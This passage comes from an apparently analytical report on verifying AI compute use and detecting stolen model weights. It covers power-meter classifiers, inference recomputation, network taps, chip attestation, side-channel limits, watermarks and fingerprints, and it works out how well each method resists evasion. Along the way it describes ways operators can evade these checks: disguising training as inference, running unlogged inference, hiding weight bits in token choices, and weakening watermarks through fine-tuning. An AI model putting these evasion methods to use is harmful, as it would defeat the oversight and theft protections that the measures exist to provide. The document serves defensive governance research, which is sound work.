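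At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the pace was steady but only 59% when it drifted slightly. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Ordinary smart meters are far too slow, often recording a customer's use only every 15 minutes or every hour.

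These results apply to one dominant training run. In the simulation, that run had 90% of the facility's peak AI power, and four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. The same eight small jobs also ran in the innocent version of the facility, where inference replaced the dominant run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore treated fine-tuning as normal background and set their threshold so that this background would rarely cause an alarm. Their study doesn't show that a building's meter can find a small fine-tuning run.

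Each simulated fine-tuning run used about 1.25% of the peak AI power. A thief's job could use a much smaller share. One server with eight H200s draws about 11 kilowatts, or roughly 0.1% of the load at a 10-megawatt site.

A regular rhythm doesn't prove that a cluster is training a model. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads with a similar cycle, including inference requests that arrived in regular bursts. Their classifiers mislabeled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training. Lawful batch jobs, such as processing a large collection of documents overnight, might be mislabeled too.

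A smooth load also doesn't prove that nobody is training. Operators have good reasons to reduce large power swings, which can damage equipment and disturb the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that software completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power use. An inspector who relied on a building's meter would have to know what smoothing the operator used and whether it could be switched off for a test.

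### What disguise costs

An operator can disguise training to look more like inference, but this usually slows the training or wastes computation. For each of the three experiments, the table gives the disguised case that was hardest to detect and the range of slowdown or wasted computation that the team measured for its disguises.

| Experiment | Detection in the hardest case | Cost of disguise |
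|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip counters | 43% | Not measured |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, cable probe | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule | 28–69% lower training speed |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated building meter | 27% of five-minute periods, but 87% of runs within a day | 93–267% more compute |

The 87% figure is the detection rate for the best-hidden runs after combining 24 hours of readings, which still missed the other 13%. The false-alarm rate was about 0.1% per run.

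In both experiments on real chips, the hardest case was low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. This makes small clusters harder to detect, because a thief with a single server doesn't have enough memory to fine-tune a frontier model any other way. Rahman and Tajdari's 43% result came from a test in which the classifier had no examples of that kind of disguise and the person hiding the run knew how an earlier version worked. Once they added examples, the classifier caught all such runs, so detection depends on which side has more recently studied the other's methods.

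The extra compute needed for disguise is a serious deterrent only for long jobs. At the rates in the table, the eight-week reinforcement-learning run described earlier would take 11 to 29 weeks, giving inspectors more time to find it. A one-hour fine-tuning job would take between an hour and a half and four hours. Kimpson and colleagues measured the extra compute on a model with only 30 million parameters, so the figure for a frontier model could be higher or lower.

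Short jobs also leave less data to analyze. In the simulation, monitoring the building's meter detected only 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour, even though those runs made up most of the facility's workload.

### How much work can an energy bill hide?

Every operation in training or inference uses energy, so an inspector could ignore the rhythm and compare a site's total electricity use with the work its operator has declared. This comparison would apply to a stolen model that only runs inference, which the other tests don't cover.

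Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a comparison could miss:

most hidden operations = (highest − lowest plausible energy for declared work and overhead) / lowest energy per hidden operation

The gap between the highest and lowest plausible energy is large because the same number of operations can take very different amounts of power, depending on the precision of the arithmetic and even on the numbers being multiplied. From measurements on A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that a power meter alone could miss hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chips' entire declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because chips perform less precise arithmetic faster. It is a cautious upper limit, calculated by assuming the worst about every unknown at once, but a schedule the team constructed could hide at least 41%.

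If inspectors can rerun the declared work and measure its energy use under the same conditions, along with other checks, the limit falls to 5.9%. That would be a strong result against a giant training run, but even at a site with only 136 chips, 5.9% is equivalent to eight chips. At a site with 1,000 H200s, it would be equivalent to 59 chips, or about seven servers. By the figures given earlier, those could run over 100 simultaneous conversations with K2.6.

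### Checking for undeclared work

Inspectors can record what the declared work looks like and investigate anything different, instead of looking for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposed this approach, and Kimpson tested it on an H200 chip running a small, 168-million-parameter model. Kimpson's classifier learned only from recordings of the chip processing prompts, generating answers and sitting idle.

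The detector caught all 188 training episodes that Kimpson hid among the declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. It raised no false alarms while the chip was generating answers, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as six an hour for each chip, which would be unmanageable at a site with thousands of chips.

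The test also depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left some kinds of declared work out of them, the monitor either raised almost constant alarms or, with a badly set threshold, missed all 188 episodes without warning. Training during the reference recording could also stop the monitor from detecting training later. Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording, repeat it on several days and test the monitor with training they had arranged. A commercial site that serves many models would need recordings of each, and nobody has tested how well the method works there.

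### Customers who split a job

A customer who rents chips could divide one training job among several accounts or cloud providers, so that each part looks too small to report. Banks face a similar problem when customers split large payments, and respond by adding up related transactions.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes doing the same for computing. Providers already collect customers' names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses. They also know which hardware each customer rents and for how long, and can measure the traffic between machines without reading the customer's data.

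One method first compares each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second and the speed of data transfer between servers. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds any of them counts as possible training. The method then adds up a customer's possible training jobs if they follow one another or exchange a lot of data while running at the same time. If the total passes the legal limit or the combined speed is too high, an inspector examines the jobs more closely. Providers would share records of these jobs with each other or with a regulator, using codes instead of customers' names.

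Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can add misleading activity to a job but can't remove the computation that training requires. Their argument is convincing for large training runs, although they have not tested the system on real cloud customers. The method also depends on reliable identity checks because it adds up each customer's jobs. Someone who rents through several front companies would look like several customers unless the providers discovered the connection.

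A small fine-tuning job would pass unnoticed even under the customer's real name. Seferis and Fist suggest a first threshold of 10^24 FLOP, about 80,000 times what the one-hour job needs. That job also fits on one server, so there would be no traffic between servers to measure. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their approach doesn't prevent people from cheaply removing the safeguards of open-weight models. It doesn't prevent this with stolen models either.

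The argument that heavy data traffic would reveal a training job split across several sites has also weakened for larger runs. It rested partly on the fact that researchers had tested methods that need much less traffic only on models with up to 1 billion parameters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a model with 72 billion parameters that its developers have since trained with such methods. Rahman's simulation suggests that a developer could exceed 10^24 FLOP within two years over ordinary internet connections, without any site passing the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s. Rahman recommends whistleblower programs, chip tracking, forensic accounting and limits on the memory of unregistered clusters.

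Power measurements might show that sites are working closely together. According to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), a conventional training job spread over several campuses makes power use at each one rise and fall in the same rhythm, which grid operators could look for. Sites that exchange updates only occasionally would have less need to synchronize.

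### Stolen and licensed models both run inference

Some training consists mostly of inference. If an operator splits a reinforcement-learning run so that one site only generates attempts at the training tasks, a classifier at that site would correctly report inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as the two become more alike.

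A thief who runs a stolen model unchanged does no training, so all the classifiers described here should label the work as inference, just as they would for a licensed model. Better accuracy wouldn't solve this, because their developers want them to work on any model. Gargiulo and Kulp tested theirs on unfamiliar models for that reason, and Rahman and Tajdari removed absolute power and memory levels from the step that separates training from inference so that it wouldn't depend on the models they had used.

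Kimpson's test for undeclared work might detect a model with a very different design, but the experiment used only one design, and the hidden work was always training. A stolen model could have the same design as a licensed one, for example if the site is allowed to run an earlier version. The chips would perform the same operations on different numbers. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates twenty ways to govern inference and finds that they offer little protection against capable operators who refuse to cooperate. A cooperating operator could let inspectors check the model itself, but inspectors would have no reason to ask if the site's measurements were classified as inference.

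## Can an inspector tell which model is running?

A power meter can't distinguish a stolen model from a licensed one of the same design, but the two models produce different text. An inspector who has the licensed model can run it again on a customer's question and compare the result with the answer the customer received. This is inference verification, which means checking that outputs came from the declared model, usually by recomputing a sample. It works well on answers the operator has logged. Finding unlogged work requires other methods, most of which have been proposed but not yet built.

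### Recomputing a sample

The operator first commits to the weights it is allowed to run by giving the inspector a hash of them. A hash is a short string that anyone can calculate from a file, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. Changing a single weight changes the whole hash, so the operator can't later present another model as the approved one.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) describe the rest of the procedure in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A server logs every question and answer, along with the versions of the model and code that produced the answer. A separate verification server picks logged answers at random, reruns them on a trusted copy of the model and reports any significant differences. Hashes of the log entries go into a ledger, which makes later changes to the log easy to notice.

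Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it. A model generates one token at a time, but the verification server already has the full answer, so it can process all the tokens at once and calculate which token the model would have produced at each position. Rinberg and colleagues report that chips typically process text 3 to 10 times as fast this way.

A hash identifies the approved weights but doesn't show where they came from. An operator could submit a stolen model under a new name. Comparing its hash with the original developer's might not help, because converting the weights from 8 bits to 4 changes the hash. Inspectors would have to examine each model before approving it and treat any other model as forbidden. A list of the hashes of known stolen models would be much easier to evade.

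### Why the same model gives different answers

Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random. The model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The software generates all the random numbers from a starting number called a seed. If the operator logs the seed, an inspector can reproduce the same random numbers.

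A model may give different answers to the same prompt even with the random element switched off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that put one prompt to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times under this setting and got 80 different answers.

This happens because chips round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds that back to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240.

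Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to the number of conversations in a batch. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and type of chips also affect the output, and that in reasoning models a tiny early difference can lead to a completely different chain of thought. The verification server therefore works through the operator's answer instead of writing its own, so that if one token differs, it can still check the rest.

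### Setting a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues measure how far each token is from the one the inspector expected:

divergence = inspector's total for its own choice − inspector's total for the operator's token

Each total is the model's score plus the random number from the shared seed. If both sides chose the same token, the divergence is zero. Rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, which gives a small divergence. A token that the approved model would almost never choose gives a large one. The inspector averages the divergence over many tokens and compares it with a threshold set by running the approved model on trusted hardware.

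In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a model from a 4-bit copy of itself almost perfectly after 300 tokens, or about 225 words. An unrelated model should be easier to recognize than such a copy, but a lightly fine-tuned version of the licensed model could be harder.

The threshold also depends on which differences the inspector accepts as legitimate. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed the operator to use either A100s or H200s, honest results for one model varied so much that a small change in its randomness setting became hard to detect. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* found that the method wrongly flagged honest 4-bit models when the reference was a full-precision copy. With a 4-bit reference, it flagged every maliciously altered version of three small models and no honest ones. So inspectors need to know what hardware and number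 format the operator uses.

In another approach, the operator supplies a compressed record of the model's internal calculations. The version by Karvonen and colleagues needs only two tokens to detect a 4-bit copy. *TOPLOC*, an earlier scheme that stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, detected all changes of model, prompt or precision in its own tests, although Karvonen and colleagues found that it missed small changes such as 4-bit copies. These records are weaker evidence against stolen models, because they show that the approved model processed the text at some point, but another model could have written it. Comparing tokens under a shared seed tests which model wrote the text.

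### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that inspectors may not need a tolerance for numerical differences between runs. In Cankaya's experiments, repeated runs matched to the last bit if they used the same weights, software, batch size and type of chip, and divided the model among chips in the same way. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator would have to log one extra number per step.

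The inspector doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how several Nvidia chips round numbers. In one test on part of a 4-billion-parameter model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program doesn't yet handle the sparse models that most frontier developers use, but Cankaya looked at one such model and found nothing that would require new kinds of arithmetic.

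One model, Kimi K2 Thinking (an earlier relative of K2.6), gave varying results on identical hardware. Cankaya traced the problem to the software that unpacked the model's 4-bit weights. Other software for 4-bit models did not have this problem, so inspectors could require operators to use that instead.

Developers can also remove the effect of batch size by always adding numbers in the same order. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program for running models, now offer this. Cankaya reports that an early version reduced output by about 20%, but DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with its own version.

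With ordinary software, extra conversations that the operator hides in a batch alter the rounding of the logged ones, so an inspector can tell that the batch was larger than reported. Software that removes this effect also removes the clue, and Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require ordinary software for this reason. The clue would mainly expose hidden use of the licensed model, because a stolen model has different weights and would normally run in its own batches.

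### A test designed to stop theft

Rinberg and colleagues originally developed their check to catch people stealing model weights. An attacker who controls a company's inference server could hide the weights in ordinary-looking answers by choosing among plausible tokens in a pattern that an accomplice can decode. Recomputation limits the attacker to tokens that the model might have produced from the logged seed.

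The team tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. At each position in an answer, they counted how many tokens the check would accept. An attacker can hide at most one bit where the check accepts two tokens, and nothing where it accepts only one. For the largest model, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what an attacker could send without it. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

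The paper by Rinberg and colleagues gives two different limits for the false-alarm rate, 10^-2 (1%) in the abstract and 10^-2 percent (0.01%) in the main text. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses the lower figure. The difference matters because the check scores one token at a time. If false alarms were independent, an honest 500-token answer would contain at least one about 5% of the time at the lower rate and 99% of the time at the higher. Rinberg and colleagues let each security team decide how to combine the scores of many tokens.

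The same check can expose an undeclared model. If an operator uses a stolen model to answer customers and logs the answers as the licensed model's output, many of the tokens won't match those the licensed model would have generated from the same seed.

### How many answers to check

Suppose a fraction f of the logged answers are false and the inspector checks n of them at random:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

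If 1% of the logged answers are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false answer, as in the chip registry example, and checking 460 raises the chance to 99%. The total number of logged answers barely affects these chances as long as it is much larger than the sample.

The table shows the formula's results for one eight-chip server that runs a stolen model and falsely logs its answers. These results assume that every chip at the site produces the same number of answers.

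| Chips at the site | Share of answers that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 370 |
| 10,000 | 0.08% | 3,700 |
| 100,000 | 0.008% | 37,000 |

Even 37,000 checks a day would take little equipment for a site with 100,000 AI chips. Cankaya estimates that three ordinary server processors could recompute 3,200 answers a day from a model with 100 billion active parameters, and that the same work would take at least 30 processors if they also had to imitate a chip's rounding. At the higher figure, 37,000 checks a day would take at least 350 processors.

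The formula holds only if the check is never wrong. If 0.1% of honest answers failed, 37,000 checks would produce about 37 false alarms along with three real discoveries. Exact reproduction is therefore most useful at large sites, where allowing a tolerance could make the few real cases hard to find among the false alarms. As with chip inspections, the choice of sample has to stay secret.

### Taking the log out of the operator's hands

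All these percentages refer to answers in the log, and a thief has little reason to log a stolen model's answers. If a server runs the model without logging anything, f is zero and no number of checks will detect it. Rinberg and colleagues assume a trusted system that records every message. A company looking for an intruder on its own servers can provide one, but inspectors can't rely on one when the suspect owns the building.

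*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes giving inspectors their own record of a site's traffic, made by network taps. The taps are part of a gateway device on every data cable that leaves the site, usually placed where incoming traffic has already been decrypted. To make it harder to hide data, the gateway first overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the sender could choose freely and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries less information. It then hashes the packets' contents and sends the hashes to the inspector.

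The operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks a hash, and the operator has to produce the matching data and rerun the work in a secured facility. If the operator can't do this, it has sent or received something it can't explain.

The design avoids any processor that both sides would have to trust. A passive optical splitter copies the light in a cable without electronics, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspector. To generate the random values for the packet headers, each side's device commits to a number before learning the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result.

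A site with 100,000 chips would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the site's cost. These figures assume the worst case, in which every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of overhead.

Nobody has yet tested the full design, and it works only if the gateway is the only way for data to leave. Even then, an operator could hide data in the answers. Using the results of Rinberg and colleagues, the paper estimates that this could send out 0.1 bits per token, or 40 megabits per second at a site with 200,000 chips. At that rate, a 1-terabyte model would take less than three days to send. Exact reproduction would prevent most of this leakage.

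The gateway also can't prevent hidden work inside the building. The paper argues that the gateway stops the operator from getting the results out, since useful results are usually much larger than the remaining leaks could carry. That is true of model weights, but a hacking or research agent might work for days and produce only a few pages of text. The paper acknowledges this risk and says other methods have to address it. The gateway doesn't limit what an operator could hide in incoming traffic either, so a stolen model could get into the site that way.

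Baker and colleagues also suggest tapping the connections between chips. This would help when a model is spread over many servers, but K2.6 fits in one, so the cables outside it would carry little more than questions and answers. Recording the traffic inside the server would be harder, and the strongest taps need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

### Accounting for time and memory

If inspectors know how much work the chips could have done, they can look for a gap:

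unexplained chip time = total chip time − time needed for declared work − confirmed idle time

An inspector can recompute a sample of the declared work to estimate how long the work should take. Idle time is harder to confirm because a commercial service needs spare chips for busy hours, and a thief could use those chips at night.

Baker and colleagues would use power meters and other sensors to estimate the total. The best energy comparison described earlier could still miss about seven servers at a site with 1,000 H200s. Inspectors would also have to predict how efficiently a given cluster can do a given job, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

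Memory may be a better clue to a small operation, because a stolen model has to fit in memory even if the operator rarely uses it. If a server with eight H200s already runs a licensed model the size of K2.6, a second model of that size would leave almost no memory for conversations, and the operator would have to explain why the server handled so few. But a B300 server could hold both models and still have more than 1,100 gigabytes free.

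An operator could also set aside a whole server for the stolen model, and inspectors would then have to find out what is in that server's memory. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) mentions periodic memory wipes, which would force the operator to reload every model. Inspectors would also have to open some servers to check for undeclared drives that could hold a copy of the model.

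### Asking the chip

Some AI chips can sign a statement about the software they have loaded, which is called attestation. It is used with a protected mode in which the machine's owner can't read or alter what the chip is doing. If trusted software hashed a model's weights whenever a chip loaded them, an inspector could receive a signed list of every model that had run. The list would cover unlogged work too, provided that all of every chip's time had to be accounted for. Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could eventually give the most precise verification of any method.

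The H100 already has a protected mode, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that attestation on AI chips still needs research before governments could rely on it. The paper also reports that the protected mode did not cover several chips working together, as they must to run a frontier model. That finding comes from older sources and may be out of date.

A more lasting problem is that attestation makes everyone depend on the chipmaker's keys and internal software, as Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next*. An American cloud company may be happy to trust Nvidia when it checks a customer, but a treaty between rivals would require China to trust an American designer and the United States to trust Huawei. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a survey that found no way of verifying how a chip was made to be sufficient on its own against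 a highly capable adversary. According to Baker and colleagues, chips without secure attestation would also need to be replaced, because an operator could otherwise run the stolen model on them.

### Other ways out of the building

Network taps can't catch data that leaves by another route. Any electronic equipment gives off signals, such as radio waves, that could carry information to a receiver outside. MIRI, reporting on a three-week study of these side channels, proposes limiting them to a few kilobits per second because blocking them completely would cost far more. The proposed defenses include metal enclosures, deliberate interference, sensors, guards and unannounced inspections.

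MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks, at most about 0.5% of the racks' price. Guards and inspections would add to this, and taking ten racks apart could destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware. Nobody has built a prototype, so the costs and the kilobit limit are both uncertain.

The limit would be much better at protecting weights than at stopping someone from using a stolen model. At 5 kilobits per second, sending out a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter would take more than three years. The same channel could carry about 150 tokens per second at four bytes per token, enough for three of the continuous conversations used to measure K2.6's speed.

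### Privacy and trust

Recomputing an answer requires the model's weights and the customer's conversation, which a developer checking its own servers already has but a foreign inspector does not. The operator may also reasonably fear that an inspection is a way to steal its model. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides help to secure, which would release the result but keep the weights and conversations inside.

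Hashes can leak information too if they cover very little text. A model's vocabulary has around 200,000 tokens, so an inspector could hash each one in advance and then identify the token behind any hash that covers only one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* therefore recommends sending at least ten tokens together, or hashing many packets at once.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data, including the model's weights. Early versions were extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite one that took 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Newer systems save time by proving only a random sample of the steps. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Song reports a proof that took 450 seconds on a graphics chip for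 a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

Song's system is meant to show customers that they are getting the model they paid for. By default it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation, and stricter settings add overhead. It proves only that the operator has a valid calculation for a given answer, so it can't reveal what else the chips were doing.

The methods differ in what each side has to trust and in how close they are to use.

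| Method | What the inspector must trust | What the operator must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing logged answers | The log | The machine that holds its weights during the check | Software available, with detection tests on models up to 30 billion parameters |
| Network taps | Its own hashing device and the guards around the site | The facility that reruns the work | Design only |
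| Time and memory accounting | Sensors and records of idle chips | Sensors that might reveal business secrets | Early experiments |
| Attestation | The chip's designer and factory | The same designer and factory | Present in some chips but not ready for inspections |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the approved hash | That the proof reveals nothing else | Prototypes |

A developer could start recomputing its own logs now to help catch an intruder or insider using its servers. Inspectors facing a hostile state would also need taps or trustworthy chips, access to the site, and years of preparation. Both cases require the operator to take part. *From Models to Services* (2026) surveys ways to verify what an AI service is running and finds only one that a customer can use without the provider's help, which is to compare the service's answers statistically with those of a reference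 copy of the model.

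## Can a model's outputs or effects reveal a hidden copy?

An investigator who can't enter a building may still recognize a stolen model from what it writes. This relies on a model fingerprint, a trait of a model's outputs or weights that identifies the model or its descendants. Developers can plant fingerprints, and training also leaves natural ones. The table shows what an investigator needs for each kind.

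| Fingerprint | Origin | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Secret mark in the weights | Developer adds it | The weights or, for some marks, only published text |
| Planted response to a secret prompt | Developer trains it in | The ability to question the model |
| Natural habits | Arise during training | The ability to question the model, or the weights |

Marks and planted responses can help identify a stolen model only if the developer added them before the theft. Without them, investigators can still look for patterns that occur naturally in the model's outputs.

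### Marks that only the weights reveal

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested a forensic watermark that identifies individual copies of a model. The developer writes a 128-bit message giving the time and the server where the copy is stored, adds error-correcting bits, and spreads the result over randomly chosen weights in one layer, changing each weight very slightly. Someone who knows which weights were chosen can read the message. Computing the watermark took 0.1 seconds on one A100, so a developer could give every server its own version. A recovered copy would then show where and when the theft happened.

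After light fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the mark's raw bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the whole message. The one-hour job described earlier uses 60 million tokens, 50 times as many. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. They did find that a thief could compress a model about 16-fold to smuggle it out, then retrain it to restore most of its quality. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the retraining took 1 billion tokens. A mark would have to survive both the compression and the retraining, which is much harder than surviving the fine-tuning they tried.

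Weights also have natural patterns. Comparing two files number by number can miss them, because different weights can do exactly the same thing. If a model only ever uses two tables, A and B, multiplied together, then for any table O that has an inverse O⁻¹,

(A × O⁻¹) × (O × B) = A × B

Every number in the two tables can change without changing the tables' product. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) calculate a fingerprint from properties that such changes don't affect, using the weights of a model's attention layers, which relate the tokens in a text to one another. They report that the fingerprint survives fine-tuning, conversion to lower precision and the removal of some weights, and that it produces fewer false alarms than earlier methods.

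These tests come late in an investigation. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that tests that read the parameters have mostly been practical for open models, whose weights anyone can download. For a stolen model, police would first have to seize a server, or an informant or seller would have to hand over a file. A match would then be close to proof, because 128 random bits would agree by chance about once in 3 × 10^38 tries. But the developer would need to have deposited its list of marked weights with a third party beforehand. Otherwise, a dishonest accuser with the file could choose weights that happened to encode a message.

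### A mark that shows in published text

The software that chooses a model's tokens adds an ordinary text watermark by slightly favoring a secret list of words. This preference isn't in the model's weights, so a thief who runs them with other software produces text without the watermark. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes training the preference into the weights of a sparse model, which sends each token to a few of its many expert subnetworks.

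The developer uses a secret key to choose a random "green list" of tokens and a few of the model's experts, then trains those experts to favor green tokens. In one Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, the three marked experts are hidden among 1,020 candidates. To test a suspicious text, the developer runs it through its own copy of the model and notes where the marked experts would have been active. It then checks whether the tokens that follow are green more often than an unmarked copy would predict. The test needs only text from the suspect, but it requires the developer's help because nobody else has the key and both the marked and unmarked copies of the model.

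Across eight models, the test detected the mark in an average of 92.5% of cases, with a 1% false-alarm rate. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning aimed at weakening the mark, the test still detected it in 60% to 66% of cases. The mark lowered the models' benchmark accuracy by only 0.4% on average. But it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 14%, which a leading developer might hesitate to accept in its best product.

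A 1% false-alarm rate is low enough for checking a ransom note but too high for searching the internet. If investigators scanned 100,000 documents and 10 came from a stolen model, they would get about 1,000 false alarms and 9 real matches.

Even a correct watermark match doesn't show where the model was running. The developer's own service produces text with the same watermark, so a criminal who used an ordinary account would leave the same evidence as one who ran stolen weights. To tell these cases apart, the developer could search its logs for the text or give each version of the model a different key. A match would be the strongest evidence of a stolen copy if the developer had never released the model, because no outsider should have any text from it.

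### Questions with telling answers

A developer can train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. If investigators can query a suspicious service, they can send it that prompt, and a service that gives the same answer is probably running that model.

Fine-tuning easily removes some planted responses. *KinGuard* (2026) compares several methods after fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation on 6,000 to 52,000 examples, roughly the scale of the one-hour job. Fine-tuning completely erased the responses planted by one older method, Chain&Hash, and made those planted by another unreliable. The paper's own method, which plants a body of knowledge instead of a single phrase and answer, lasted better. It also kept working in every case when the researchers randomly deleted 10% of the characters in the questions. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its planted fingerprints survived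 fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. Because survival varies so much between methods, a developer has to test its own.

A model's natural habits can help identify its copies without any preparation by the developer. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for multiple-choice questions to which a model consistently gives a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely give. Sharing many unusual mistakes is stronger evidence of copying than sharing correct answers, which unrelated models often do. In one example, a fine-tuned descendant gave the same answer as the original to 39 of 40 selected questions, while an unrelated model did so for 10. With randomly chosen questions, the figures were 32 and 21.

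In 770 comparisons among 56 public models, Stemma recognized 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. These pairs included models that developers had altered in various ways, so the result already accounts for some further training. In a separate test with 91 installations that used different settings, Stemma recognized 93.5%. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) instead uses prompts designed to push a model to prefer one token over another. It reports almost no false alarms across about 700 suspect models, but notes that a service can weaken the test by limiting how many questions a customer may ask.

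Stemma's results assume that the operator doesn't try to recognize the test questions or change the answers, but someone running a stolen model has strong reason to do so. The method therefore works best on a public service whose operator doesn't expect a test, such as the rival service that Banerjee thought a developer could expose.

Repeating a test may not remove false alarms. If a developer checked 5,000 innocent services using a test with a 1% false alarm rate, it would wrongly flag about 50, and those 50 would probably make the same odd mistakes when retested. A different kind of fingerprint would be more useful as a second check.

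### Stolen or distilled?

A model trained on another model's answers, a process called distillation, can pick up its habits without anyone stealing the weights. When te Lintelo and colleagues trained a new model on the outputs of a marked one, their test still detected the mark in 79% to 81% of cases. A match therefore helps a developer prove that someone copied its model by theft or distillation, but it does little to show which. If the test detects 92.5% of stolen copies and about 80% of distilled ones, a match raises the odds of theft relative to distillation by a factor of only about 1.2. If the thief has fine-tuned the copy to weaken the mark, a match slightly favors distillation.

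A second mark could help to distinguish stolen weights from distillation. According to te Lintelo and colleagues, an earlier method called PathMark survives the theft of the weights but not distillation. It marks how a sparse model chooses experts when it receives secret inputs. If a developer used both methods, finding both marks would point to stolen weights. Finding only the text mark would suggest distillation, unless fine-tuning had damaged PathMark. To look for PathMark, investigators would need to query the model or obtain its weights. If they had the weights, they could also look for a forensic watermark, which a distilled model should lack because it has its own weights.

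Researchers are also trying to trace distillation directly. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) presents a method intended to trace particular outputs of a distilled model to the earlier models they came from, and applies it to three open reasoning models. When a suspect model's answers resemble a closed model's, such work could help show that the resemblance comes from distillation, which may be innocent or a different violation, rather than from copying the model itself.

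In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They also report that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If K3 turned out to share some of Fable 5's habits, distillation could explain the similarity without any stolen weights.

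The evidence came from the American companies' own services. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists signs of distillation, including groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and up to millions of questions on one topic. MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The agencies also advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.

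A single account may look ordinary. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, so the pattern becomes clear only when someone connects the accounts. The agencies therefore want AI developers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they see.

None of this would expose a hidden cluster running stolen weights, because the thief, unlike a distiller, doesn't need to keep sending questions to the original service. The advisory's other main proposal, giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers, wouldn't affect a thief either.

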